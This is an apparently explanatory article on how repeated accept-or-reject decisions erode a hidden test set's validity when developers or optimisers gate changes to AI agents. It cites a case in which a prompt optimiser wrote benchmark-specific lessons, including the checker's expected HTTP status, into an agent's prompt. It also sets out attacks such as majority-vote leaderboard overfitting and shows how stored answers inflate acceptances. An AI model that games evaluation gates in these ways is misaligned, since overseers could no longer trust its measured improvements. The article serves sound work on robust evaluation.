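# Reusing a hidden test set: how repeated accept-or-reject decisions erode its validity, and how to budget for it

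## What does a hidden test set guarantee the first time it is used?

A hidden test set is a collection of labelled tasks that a developer keeps away from a system under development and uses only to measure it. Machine learning has relied on such sets for decades because a system usually does better on the data used to develop it than on new data. In the standard procedure, the developer uses the set once, at the end of a project, for a final score. Many developers now use it throughout the project. Software compares each proposed change with the current version on the hidden tasks, keeps the change if it scores well enough, and discards it otherwise, sometimes repeating this hundreds of times on the same tasks. The first decision is sound, but each later one is less trustworthy because more changes have had a chance to pass by luck and earlier results have started to influence what the developer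 proposes.

### An agent that edits its own prompt

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) built a small version of this loop. A language model with frozen weights solves grade-school mathematics problems, guided by a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every problem. In each round, a second model suggests one edit to the prompt, such as a new instruction or a deletion. Software runs the first model with and without the edit on a small set of held-back problems, then accepts or rejects the edit. If the edit is accepted, the next round starts from the edited prompt.

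A gate is a rule for accepting or rejecting a proposed change after comparing the changed version (the candidate) with the current version (the incumbent) on a test set.

Tools that improve agents automatically often contain a gate, which accepts or rejects each proposed change. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies one to an agent's "skill", a document of roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens that tells the agent how to approach a class of tasks. It splits the tasks into three groups. Edits are based on the agent's successes and failures on training tasks, the gate scores the edited skill on separate selection tasks, and the third group is used only for the final report. According to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), another optimiser, GEPA, first tries each revised prompt on a small batch of training tasks and runs the full validation set only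 on revisions that improve there. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), the gate scores a candidate on a "dev set". The selection split, validation set and dev set all serve as hidden test sets, provided that whoever writes the candidates, human or machine, cannot read the tasks.

The developer uses the gate to judge whether a candidate is better on tasks in general. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines V(A) as the expected score of system A on a task drawn at random from the whole population of tasks. The true improvement of candidate B over incumbent A is V(B) − V(A), which nobody can observe directly. The gate measures only the gain on the test set, which is the true improvement plus chance error from which tasks were drawn. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts a candidate whose true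 improvement is zero or negative.

### Only the disagreements count

The sensible way to compare two versions is to run both on the same tasks. Each task then has one of four outcomes. Suppose the test set holds 2,000 pass/fail tasks and the incumbent passes 1,200 of them:

| | Incumbent passes | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate passes | 1,113 | 113 |
| Candidate fails | 87 | 687 |

The candidate scores 61.3% and the incumbent 60%. Both pass 1,113 tasks and both fail 687, so the difference comes entirely from the other 200, where the candidate has 113 wins and 87 losses. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts every item this way, as a win, a regression or a tie, and bases its gate on the wins and regressions alone.

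Testing both versions on the same tasks removes a large source of noise, because an easy task is easy for both. With separate samples of 2,000 tasks each and success rates around 60%, the candidate would need to lead by about 2.5 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If both versions run on the same 2,000 tasks and get different results on 10% of them, a lead of roughly half that size is enough. Separate samples would each need nearly five times as many tasks to give the same precision.

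The test compares the candidate's wins with tosses of a fair coin. Let d be the probability that the two versions differ on a random task, and let q be the probability that the candidate wins when they differ. The candidate gains dq and loses d(1 − q), so its true improvement is d(2q − 1). If it has no true improvement, q is at most 1/2, so on each task where the versions differ, the candidate is no more likely to win than a fair coin is to land heads.

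Now take the number of differing tasks, M, as given. The tasks are independent draws, so the number of wins behaves like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin with bias q. Among all coins with q at or below 1/2, the fair one produces high counts most often. The probability that a fair coin gives w or more heads is thus a ceiling on the probability that a worthless candidate gets w or more wins:

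p(w, M) = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ w)

The gate accepts if this number is no larger than the tolerance for error. Statisticians call the procedure the one-sided exact sign test or, for pass/fail data, the exact form of McNemar's test. It is "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a large-sample approximation, so it works even when only a handful of tasks differ. In an example from Wang and colleagues, five wins against three losses do not pass, because eight tosses of a fair coin give five or more heads 36% of the time. In another, eight wins against none pass, because the chance of eight heads is only 0.4%. Sun and colleagues prove that the ceiling holds for every value of M, which matters because nobody knows before the run how many tasks will differ.

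### 113 wins out of 200

From here on, I use the example above of 2,000 tasks, 200 with differing results, and a 5% tolerance for error. A fair coin tossed 200 times gives at least 112 heads with probability 5.18%, just over the tolerance, and at least 113 with probability 3.84%. So the candidate needs at least 113 wins. With 113 wins and 87 losses, its net gain is 26 tasks in 2,000, or 1.3 percentage points.

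By contrast, the rule that ZayxShawn describes as near-universal keeps an edit whenever the score goes up. If the candidate and the incumbent get different results on 200 tasks, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent wins 101 or more of them 47% of the time, so the rule accepts nearly half of these worthless edits on its first use, before reuse has done any damage.

The 1.3-point threshold depends on how often the two versions disagree. A net gain of 26 from 26 wins and no losses would be convincing evidence of an improvement, but with 513 wins and 487 losses, a fair coin would produce a net gain at least that large about one time in five. A larger test set also lowers the threshold, though slowly. With 8,000 tasks and the versions differing on 800, it falls to about 0.6 points. ZayxShawn's gate used 40 problems. If two prompts differed on 10% of those, even four wins out of four would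 have a probability of 6.25% under a fair coin, so a fixed sign test at 5% could not accept any change.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finds, tunes and confirms an edit to itself on practice tasks at night, then faces tasks that played no part in that search. The edited agent completed 45.2% of attempts and the unchanged one 41.6%. Among paired attempts, only the edited agent succeeded in 15.5%, and only the unchanged one in 11.9%. The edited agent therefore succeeded in 56.6% of the pairs where the outcomes differed. That is about the same share as 113 out of 200, but it comes from far more attempts, so the evidence is much stronger (the 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.9 to 5.2 points). The experiment ran each task with 48 random seeds, and 48 attempts at one task are not 48 independent tasks. Counting them as independent in a gate based on this design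 would overstate the evidence.

The guarantee is only that if a candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gate accepts it with probability at most 5% (3.84% with exactly 200 differing tasks). This does not mean that 95% of accepted candidates are real improvements, because that proportion depends on how many good candidates the developer proposes. If the developer proposes only candidates that are no better than the incumbent, every acceptance is false. A gate that runs for a long time can be designed to limit either the share of acceptances that are false or the run-wide error (the probability of even one false acceptance), and that is a separate choice.

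The guarantee also does little to ensure that good candidates pass. In the running example, a candidate with a true improvement of 1 point passes only about 36% of the time. At 1.3 points it passes slightly more than half the time, and at 2 points about 86%. The 1-point candidate can pass only by measuring 1.3 points or more, so whenever it passes, its measured gain is too high. A developer has good reason to conclude that a candidate that passes is better, but treating the measured gain as the size of the improvement is a little optimistic even on the first use.

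Some developers will also find the sign test too lenient about broken tasks. The candidate with 113 wins breaks 87 tasks that used to work, and the average score hides this. Wang and colleagues found that when a gate checked only the average, accepted edits with the DeepSeek-V4 model broke 36.5% of the already-solved items on one mathematics benchmark. Their remedy is to weight each loss as heavily as λ wins, so that the test compares the candidate with a coin of bias λ/(1 + λ) instead of a fair coin. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary sign test. With λ = 2, the candidate in the running example would need about 145 wins out of 200, a net gain of 4.5 points. This much stricter requirement is probably worthwhile only where breaking a working task is much worse than leaving another unsolved.

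### The condition behind the guarantee

The coin argument assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the population the developer cares about, and that the test set has had no influence on the candidate. A test set is fresh for a candidate if it meets the second condition. A set that one team has used to evaluate fifty candidates is therefore still fresh for a candidate from another team that never learned the results.

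*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, states that p-values and confidence intervals are valid only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data. Likewise, a score on held-out data is a valid estimate of a predictor's accuracy because the predictor is independent of that data. Sun and colleagues formally assume, for their gate, that the evaluation tasks are independent of the development data, of any randomness in the process that proposes changes, and of the system from which the run starts. The last condition is easy to overlook. If somebody once tuned the starting system on the hidden tasks, that tuning will give it an advantage on tasks where its results differ from a candidate's, and the gate will reject good candidates.

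This guarantee depends heavily on independence. Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent in general but contains stored answers to 26 hidden tasks that the incumbent fails. It still differs from the incumbent on 200 tasks. It wins those 26 and has an even chance on each of the other 174, of which it needs to win only 87 to pass. Storing answers to 1.3% of the test set therefore raises the chance of a false acceptance from under 4% to 53%.

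Stored answers are a realistic worry when a language model writes the candidates. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The additions included lessons for named benchmark tasks, with exact file paths and literal error strings. The lesson for a web server configuration task included the HTTP status that the automatic checker expected. An optimiser that can read the gate's tasks may well write similar notes about them, so those tasks have to stay hidden from the proposer as well as out of the training set.

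The condition is much older than machine learning. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wanted the hypothesis put as a question before anyone makes the observations that will test it. He also insisted on random sampling, and complained in *§16. Reasoning from Samples* that people violate the rules of induction very frequently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theorist constructed the theory, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that predictions confirm a theory more strongly than accommodations do. Mayo (2014) describes "double-counting" as using data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits them, and then using the same data again as evidence for it.

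Philosophers still disagree about whether double-counting is always a fault. Forensic investigators seem to do it reliably, since the same traces can lead them to a suspect and also support the case against him. The dispute matters less for a gate, because the harm can be measured as the probability that a worthless candidate passes. That probability is at most 5% with a fresh test set and 53% with 26 stored answers. A hidden test set enforces the old rule against double-counting by restricting access, so nobody has to rely on the developer's word about what came first.

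### Three ways a test set goes stale

People use "stale" or "contaminated" for several different failures, and the remedies differ.

One failure is leakage, where the tasks or their answers get into the candidate's training data or prompt. This can happen before the gate has made any decisions, for instance when somebody posts the tasks on a public website and a later model trains on them. Limiting the number of decisions doesn't help with leakage. The developer has to find and remove the affected tasks, or replace the set.

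Another problem is drift. The tasks were once a random sample of what the agent would face, but then users began to ask for other things, or a new release changed the software that the tasks refer to. This breaks the sampling condition but not independence. The sign test is still valid for the old population, but that may no longer be the population that matters. Drift affects an unused set as quickly as a heavily used one, even if the set is kept perfectly secret.

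The remaining failure is adaptive reuse, in which the gate's earlier verdicts or scores help to shape the candidates it judges later. This can happen even if no task leaks and the world doesn't change. Often the influence is deliberate. In *SkillOpt*, the optimiser records the edits that the gate rejected and how much each one lowered the score, then consults this record before proposing more. GEPA uses scores on individual validation tasks to choose which prompt to revise next. Both methods make the search more efficient, but they also mean that the test set influences the candidates from the second round onward. Adaptive reuse is easier for whoever runs the gate to control than leakage or drift, because every verdict passes through the gate, where software can count the verdicts and limit how much each one reveals.

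## Why does repeated use raise false acceptance, and how bad can it get?

Sun and colleagues trace false acceptances in a long run to three causes: picking the best-scoring of several candidates, running many tests, and adaptive reuse. Drawing a new test set for every round would eliminate only adaptive reuse, which is also the cause that the usual statistical corrections miss.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

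Many optimisers write several candidates per round and keep whichever scores highest. Suppose a round has eight candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and each gets a different result from the incumbent on 200 of the 2,000 tasks. Each candidate's measured gain then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the eight gains are independent, the highest is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above zero, so the candidate that reaches the gate shows a gain of about 1 percentage point despite being no better than the incumbent.

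The chance that at least one of the eight passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Both numbers grow with the number of candidates:

| Independent worthless candidates | Average measured gain of the luckiest | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 8 | 1.0 points | 34% |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 64% |
| 100 | 1.8 points | 99% |

(At the sign test's actual rate of 3.84%, the chances for 8 and 20 candidates are 27% and 54%.)

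Real candidates are rarely independent. Eight rewordings of the same instruction will mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so they pass or fail together and the chance of a false acceptance stays near 5%. However the candidates are related, that chance can't exceed 8 × 5% = 40%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

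Picking the highest score can also mean rejecting a good candidate. If seven candidates are worthless and the eighth has a true improvement of 1 point, the eighth scores highest only about half the time.

### Testing round after round

The same arithmetic applies to a gate that tests one candidate per round for many rounds. With a 5% test, the chance of at least one false acceptance after 20 independent worthless candidates is 64%. But this gate can make more mistakes than one that picks the best of eight in a single round, which makes at most one false acceptance. Over 200 rounds of worthless candidates, it can expect about ten. Sun and colleagues ran loops of 200 rounds with up to eight candidates each, or up to 1,600 comparisons. If every candidate were worthless, about 80 of 1,600 comparisons would pass a 5% test.

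A stricter test would help here, but new data would not, because twenty worthless candidates on twenty separate test sets still get twenty chances to be lucky. If the gate runs each of 20 tests at 0.25% instead of 5%, the union bound keeps the run-wide error at or below 5%. In the running example, this raises the requirement from 113 wins out of 200 to 121, or from a net gain of 1.3 points to 2.1. Fewer good candidates will pass, but this loss is easy to calculate. The same correction works for several candidates in one round.

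The correction works only if each of the 20 tests really has an error rate of 0.25%, and with adaptive reuse it may not.

### When earlier verdicts shape later candidates

Suppose a developer has ten worthless edits to a prompt. Each edit changes the result on a different 200 of the 2,000 tasks, with as many gains as losses in the population. The developer tests each edit separately against the same incumbent and learns only whether the score went up or down. About five edits raise the score, so the developer merges those five into a single candidate and submits it to the gate.

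The merged candidate is also worthless, because all its edits are, but each edit was chosen because it scored well by chance on this test set. If the effects of the edits add up, the merged candidate differs from the incumbent on about 1,000 tasks and shows an average net gain of 56 tasks, or 2.8 points. With 1,000 differing tasks, passing a 5% sign test requires 527 wins, which is a net gain of 2.7 points. The merged candidate therefore passes about half the time.

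Correcting for the number of tests does not fix this. The developer has used the test set eleven times, so the standard correction would run the last test at the 5%/11, or 0.45%, level. The merged candidate would still pass roughly one time in ten. On a fresh test set, the ordinary 5% test would have rejected it at least 95% of the time, because the five edits did well by luck on the old tasks, and that luck does not carry over to new ones.

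Merging the changes that worked is ordinary engineering, and nobody in the example has seen a hidden task. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with a closely related mistake, known to statisticians as Freedman's paradox. In Freedman's simulation, no explanatory variable is related to the outcome. The analyst keeps the variables that look significant, then fits a regression to them on the same data and wrongly finds significant relationships.

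Dwork and colleagues explain why the guarantee fails when each step of an analysis depends on the results of earlier steps. For any particular earlier results fixed in advance, the next step would give a misleading answer on only a small fraction of possible datasets. In practice, the earlier results come from the dataset itself, so the analyst chooses the next step partly because of chance patterns in that dataset, and the dataset may well belong to the small fraction on which this step misleads. In the example, almost any combination of five edits would be safe to test if it were fixed in advance, but the developer tests the one that suits these 2,000 tasks.

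The hidden set's influence can be hard to notice. According to Dwork and colleagues, people reuse held-out data adaptively when they tune a model's settings, select its input features or check when to stop training. A developer who stops a run when the hidden score peaks has used the hidden tasks to choose the final version, even if the proposer never received any feedback.

### The majority-vote attack

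*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this can go by describing an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see a score on hidden labels. The attacker's score climbs steadily, even though the attacker neither knows nor learns anything about the problem.

Take a test set of n questions with yes-or-no answers.

1. Fill in k answer sheets entirely at random and submit them all.
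2. For each sheet, note whether it scored above or below 50%.
3. Flip every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%.
4. Build a final sheet by taking, for each question, the majority answer over all k sheets.

(Blum and Hardt discard the sheets that score below 50%. Flipping them puts all k to use.)

A random sheet has an expected score of 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 1.1 points for 2,000 questions. After the flips, every sheet scores at least 50%. The average distance of a bell curve from its centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. So each flipped sheet has an average accuracy on the test set of ½ + δ, where

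δ = 1/√(2πn).

For 2,000 questions, δ is 0.9 points, or about 18 extra correct answers per sheet. Nobody knows which answers those are.

Now look at a single question. Each of the k sheets answers it correctly with probability ½ + δ, independently of the others. The expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by kδ, while the number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about √k/2. So the majority's advantage is 2δ√k standard deviations. As long as this is small, the probability that the majority is right is ½ plus that advantage times the height of the bell curve at its centre, 1/√(2π):

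½ + 2δ√k × 1/√(2π) = ½ + (1/π)√(k/n).

With 200 submissions and 2,000 questions, √(k/n) is 0.316, and the final sheet scores about 60%. It would score 50% on new questions, because the attacker's answers to those are random and unselected. The optimism gap (the improvement measured on the reused test set minus the true improvement) is therefore 10 points. If a gate compared this sheet with an incumbent that guesses at random, the sheet would win on about 600 questions and lose on about 400. The chance of getting at least 600 heads in 1,000 flips of a fair coin is less than one in a billion.

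Blum and Hardt ran their version against a copy of the scoring system used by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. They used 12,000 random labels. The public leaderboard score depended on 4,000 of them, and the attacker did not need to know which. That score improved with every batch of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

#### One bit is enough

The attack uses only whether each sheet scored above 50%, so hiding the exact scores does not prevent it. Rounding them doesn't either, unless the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 questions. Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places would begin to interfere with the attack only if the test set had more than ten billion labels.

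A strict threshold reduces the leak, because a rejection carries little information when nearly every sheet is rejected. If the gate reports only whether a sheet scored significantly above 50% at the 5% level, a sheet needs at least 1,038 correct answers out of 2,000 to pass. Of 200 random sheets, nine or ten pass, with an average score of 52.3%. A majority vote among those reaches about 56%, compared with 60% when the gate reports whether each sheet scored above or below 50%.

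In a normal run, the threshold also moves, because each accepted candidate becomes the incumbent and later candidates have to beat its lucky score. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, relies on this by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

Few developers would run this exact attack by accident, since submitting random answers does not improve an agent. But the merged prompt edits work the same way, with trial changes in place of random answer sheets and a merge in place of the vote. In both cases, the early submissions do not depend on feedback, and a single adaptive step at the end, combining whatever happened to score well, is enough to produce the whole gap.

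### How the damage grows with the number of decisions

The worst case depends mostly on whether earlier results can influence later candidates. If somebody fixes all k candidates before anyone looks at the test set, a standard bound applies. The probability that any of the k measured scores is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Here ε is the tolerated error, and the bound combines Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent results can stray from its expected value, with the union bound over the k candidates. Solving for ε gives a maximum error that grows like √(log k / n), so it rises slowly as candidates are added. With 2,000 tasks and 95% confidence, the error is at most 3.0 points for one candidate, 4.7 points for 200 and 6.6 points for a million.

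When the candidates are adaptive and the gate reports plain scores, the worst-case error grows like √(k/n). The majority-vote attack reaches that rate, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives a matching upper bound. The paper describes the change from log k to k as an exponential loss.

Protective mechanisms recover part of this loss by adding carefully chosen random noise to the answers, or by withholding most of them, so that no answer depends much on any single task. According to Feldman and colleagues, noise lowers the worst error to roughly k^(1/4)/√n for k queries on n tasks. If the tolerated error stays fixed, the number of permitted queries then grows with n². Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the query limit of its mechanism, Thresholdout, as roughly the square of the number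 of data points held out.

| How the developer uses the test set | Worst error after k queries | Queries possible at a fixed error | Effect of doubling the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | exponential in n | roughly squares the number, or more |
| Adaptive, plain scores reported | √(k/n) | proportional to n | doubles the number |
| Adaptive, with added noise | k^(1/4)/√n | proportional to n² | quadruples the number |

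If a developer can tolerate an error of 5 points, the bound for fixed candidates allows about 550 candidates with 2,000 tasks and about 12 million with 4,000. The majority-vote attack opens a 5-point gap after about 50 submissions on 2,000 questions and about 100 on 4,000. A larger test set therefore protects well against many fixed candidates but only modestly against adaptive ones.

These rates describe growth and are a poor guide to actual budgets. In the last row, the number of queries scales with n² times the fourth power of the tolerated error. For 2,000 tasks, n² is four million, but with a tolerated error of 0.05, the product 0.05⁴ × 2,000² is only 25. The constants that the rates leave out could make that figure much larger or smaller. For a test set of this size, the theory shows that noise helps eventually, but not that it helps within the first few hundred decisions.

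### Why no cleverer mechanism removes the limit

Two results in cryptography and data privacy show that the n² limit is not just a weakness of current methods. Both concern statistical queries, which are questions about what fraction of a population has some property, such as how often a candidate succeeds. A mechanism has n samples and must answer every query to within a small fixed error of the true value for the population, not just for its samples.

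*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient mechanism can accurately answer about n³ adaptive queries from n samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the figure to about n², which matches what known mechanisms achieve. Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on this assumption.

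The proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not which samples the mechanism holds, and who identifies those samples from the mechanism's answers. The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, a technique originally designed to trace pirated films. A distributor marks each customer's copy slightly differently, so that even if several customers mix their copies, the marks in the pirated version identify at least one of them. In the proofs, the samples correspond to the pirates and the answers to the pirated version, because accurate answers necessarily carry traces of the samples they came from. Encryption prevents the mechanism from using what the queries would otherwise reveal about the rest of the population.

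Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs roughly n² queries to identify one sample, then removes it from later queries and starts again, for a total of n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman use a code that identifies the samples one after another in a single exchange, which reduces the total to n². After identifying nearly all the samples, the analyst can easily find a query on which the samples do not represent the population.

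Unlimited computing power helps only in some cases. Hardt and Ullman note that a computationally inefficient mechanism can answer exponentially many adaptive queries if each data point can be described in few enough bits. Steinke and Ullman show that when the description takes around n² bits, even a mechanism with unlimited computing power fails after about n² queries.

These results probably matter less to somebody running a gate than the √(k/n) rate does. They concern an opponent who knows the population and wants to break the mechanism. For 2,000 tasks, n² is four million, far more decisions than most runs involve. The results also apply to mechanisms that must answer every query accurately, which a gate doesn't have to do. Blum and Hardt avoid the hardness result by giving up accurate scores for submissions that do not clearly beat the previous best. The results do rule out an efficient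 system that always gives reliable answers to any number of arbitrary questions a developer asks about a hidden test set.

### Tasks with many possible answers

The majority-vote attack depends on yes-or-no questions. If one answer is wrong, the other must be right, so an attacker can flip a set of guesses that scores below 50% and use it like one that scores above 50%. When a question has a thousand possible answers, a wrong guess rules out only one of them.

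Feldman and colleagues study this effect for classification with m classes, where the attacker starts from an accuracy of 1/m. They prove that the attacker's advantage after k queries is at most about √(k/(mn)) when k is below roughly n/m. The number of queries needed to reach a given advantage therefore grows at least in proportion to m, up to logarithmic factors. Their efficient attack achieves an advantage of only √(k/(m²n)), which left open whether the required number of queries grows in proportion to m or m².

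Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, give an efficient attack that reaches the upper bound, which shows that the growth is proportional to m. When k = 1, the attacker submits a sheet that gives answer 1 to every question. If at least 1/m of the answers are right, the attacker submits that sheet again as the final one, and otherwise submits a sheet that gives answer 2 to every question. With more queries, the attacker splits the questions into groups and does something similar in each group. As with the majority vote, only the final sheet depends on the feedback. Acharya and Suresh point out that adaptive queries before that step would not help the attacker.

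The protection weakens beyond about n/m queries. An attacker then does better by recovering the exact answers to part of the test set, and the possible gap grows like k/n regardless of the number of classes (again ignoring logarithmic factors).

Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit ImageNet, an image classification benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. Their attacker had the outputs of a standard model that was already about 75% accurate. The most effective strategy was to choose only between the model's two highest-ranked classes for each image. This raised accuracy by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. For 50,000 yes-or-no questions and the same number of queries, the majority-vote formula gives a gain of about 10 points.

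An agent's gate is still at risk despite this result, because a developer with two working versions can use them in the same way as ImageNet's two highest-ranked classes. This works even though most agent tasks, while scored only pass or fail, have an enormous number of possible answers. Suppose two equally good versions, A and B, get different results on 200 of the 2,000 tasks, with A right on 100 of them and B on the other 100. A simple program can choose between A and B using a random-looking function of the task's text, so it always makes the same choice on a given task and the developer never needs to read the hidden tasks. The developer submits 20 such programs, learns whether each one scores above or below A, swaps A and B in those that score below, and builds a final program that follows the majority of their choices on each task.

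Only the 200 disputed tasks matter, so the attack works as if the test set had 200 yes-or-no questions. The final program picks the right version on about 120 of them. Compared with A, it has about 60 wins and 40 losses, and it needs 59 wins out of 100 to pass the sign test at the 5% level. A worthless combination of two equally good versions therefore has a better than even chance of passing after 20 verdicts.

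A developer would have to do this deliberately or run an optimiser that rewards it. But the example shows that the total number of tasks can overstate the protection. The protection depends on how many tasks the available versions disagree on, and how many plausible alternatives there are for each.

### Small losses that add up

A false acceptance does more damage when the accepted version becomes the standard for the next comparison. In drug trials, this problem is called bio-creep. A new drug can win approval by being "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the existing one by more than an agreed margin. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the comparator for the next, quality can fall a long way even though each approval looks reasonable.

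*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in medical software that its manufacturer updates repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a procedure agreed in advance, without a separate review each time. The paper treats that procedure as a gate and defines an update as acceptable if it is better than the reference version on at least one measure and not worse by more than a given margin on any.

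This rule can cause a decline even when the gate makes no statistical errors. Suppose it uses sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears), with a margin of 1 point for each. One update raises sensitivity by 0.1 points and lowers specificity by 0.9. The next does the reverse. Both updates meet the rule, but together they lower each measure by 0.8 points. After ten such pairs, the software is 8 points worse on both.

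Feng and colleagues compare several policies in simulation. One tests each update against the currently approved version at a fixed error level, and another tests it against the version that was first approved. Neither limits errors over the whole sequence, and bio-creep occurred regularly under such policies. Testing against the original sets a floor on performance but allows later updates to lose all the gains from earlier ones. Policies that controlled the error rate over the whole sequence limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

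The evaluation data in this work arrives after the update has been proposed, so bio-creep can occur without a reused test set. It comes from repeated testing and from the moving comparator. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over the sequence of updates work only if the data keeps coming from the same distribution, which is doubtful for a hospital over several years.

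A gate that requires a statistically significant improvement is much less prone to false acceptance than one with a margin. In the running example, a candidate that is truly 0.5 points worse than the incumbent passes the 5% sign test less than 1% of the time. The same candidate passes about 22% of the time under the common rule of accepting any increase in the score.

Reuse makes this kind of decline hard to see. Suppose an optimiser proposes ten edits, each truly 0.5 points worse than the version it would replace and each affecting tasks that no accepted edit has touched. The rule that accepts any increase will accept about two of them, which lowers the agent's true success rate by about 1.1 points. But the gate accepted those edits because they scored well on these 2,000 tasks, so the measured success rate rises by about 1 point. Rerunning the original agent on the same test set would still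 show this apparent gain, so new tasks are needed to detect the decline.

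## How much harm does reuse do in practice?

The most direct way to measure the harm is to collect new test data and score the old models on it. By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade tuning image classifiers against the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and rescored a wide range of published models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

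That drop is large, but it resembles drift more than an optimism gap caused by adaptive reuse. Developers of the newest models had the most earlier scores to learn from, so adaptive reuse should have made those models lose the most. Instead, the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, usually by a slightly larger margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. Such a drop does little harm to a gate, because a gate only compares two versions on the same tasks.

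Kaggle's competitions offer a second natural experiment, because contestants can adapt to the public leaderboard but the final ranking depends on separate data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contestants could have overfit badly, since the majority-vote attack works on this kind of leaderboard.

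### Similar models are lucky together

The majority-vote attack uses answer sheets whose errors are independent, but real models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. An average pair agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. More than half of the images were classified correctly by at least 60 of the 66 models, and 4.7% were misclassified by all of them.

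Similarity between models helps because a test set that happens to be easy raises all their scores and hardly changes their ranking. It also makes the union bound too pessimistic. Similar models usually make mistakes on the same images, so the chance that at least one score is badly wrong is much lower than the sum of the separate chances.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models, all fixed in advance, one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still have 95% confidence that every measured accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the truth. An exact union bound for models with 75.6% accuracy allows 257,397, while Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the accuracy, allows only about 550. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models roughly quadruples the exact figure. If some images are easy for every model and the models err independently on the rest, the number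 rises to about 100 million. Real models don't quite satisfy that assumption, but Mania and colleagues argue that this probably makes the figure too low.

If the developer is adaptive, the guarantee has to cover many more models than this suggests, because it must include every model the developer might have submitted if earlier scores had come out differently. There can easily be 100 million of these. Mania and colleagues prove that if the possible submissions are similar enough, the worst error grows like k^(1/4)/√n instead of √(k/n), which is the same improvement that added noise gives.

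They also examined an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty designs randomly chosen from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the images. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%. Better models tend to be more alike, so Mania and colleagues suggest that overfitting can become harder as a field progresses.

A gate benefits less from similarity between models than a leaderboard does. If the candidate and the incumbent differ on 40 of the 2,000 tasks (2%) instead of 200 (10%), the standard deviation of the measured gain falls from 0.7 to 0.3 points, and a worthless candidate can no longer show a large gain. But it still wins more tasks than it loses 44% of the time, compared with 47% when 200 tasks differ. A gate that accepts any increase will therefore make almost as many false acceptances as before, though each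 will do less damage.

### Research agents and 32-token summaries

Researchers can't rerun ten years of ImageNet research with different feedback, but they can restart an AI agent with no memory of its last attempt. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used such restarts to study reuse on eight datasets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, and training language, diffusion and reward models.

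In each run, an "explorer" agent based on a Claude Opus model worked for up to several hundred rounds. In each round, it edited a training script, trained a model, received the model's score on a hidden validation set and decided what to try next. A second hidden set, whose scores the explorer never received, served as a check on the first. The scores on the two sets stayed close throughout the runs on all eight datasets.

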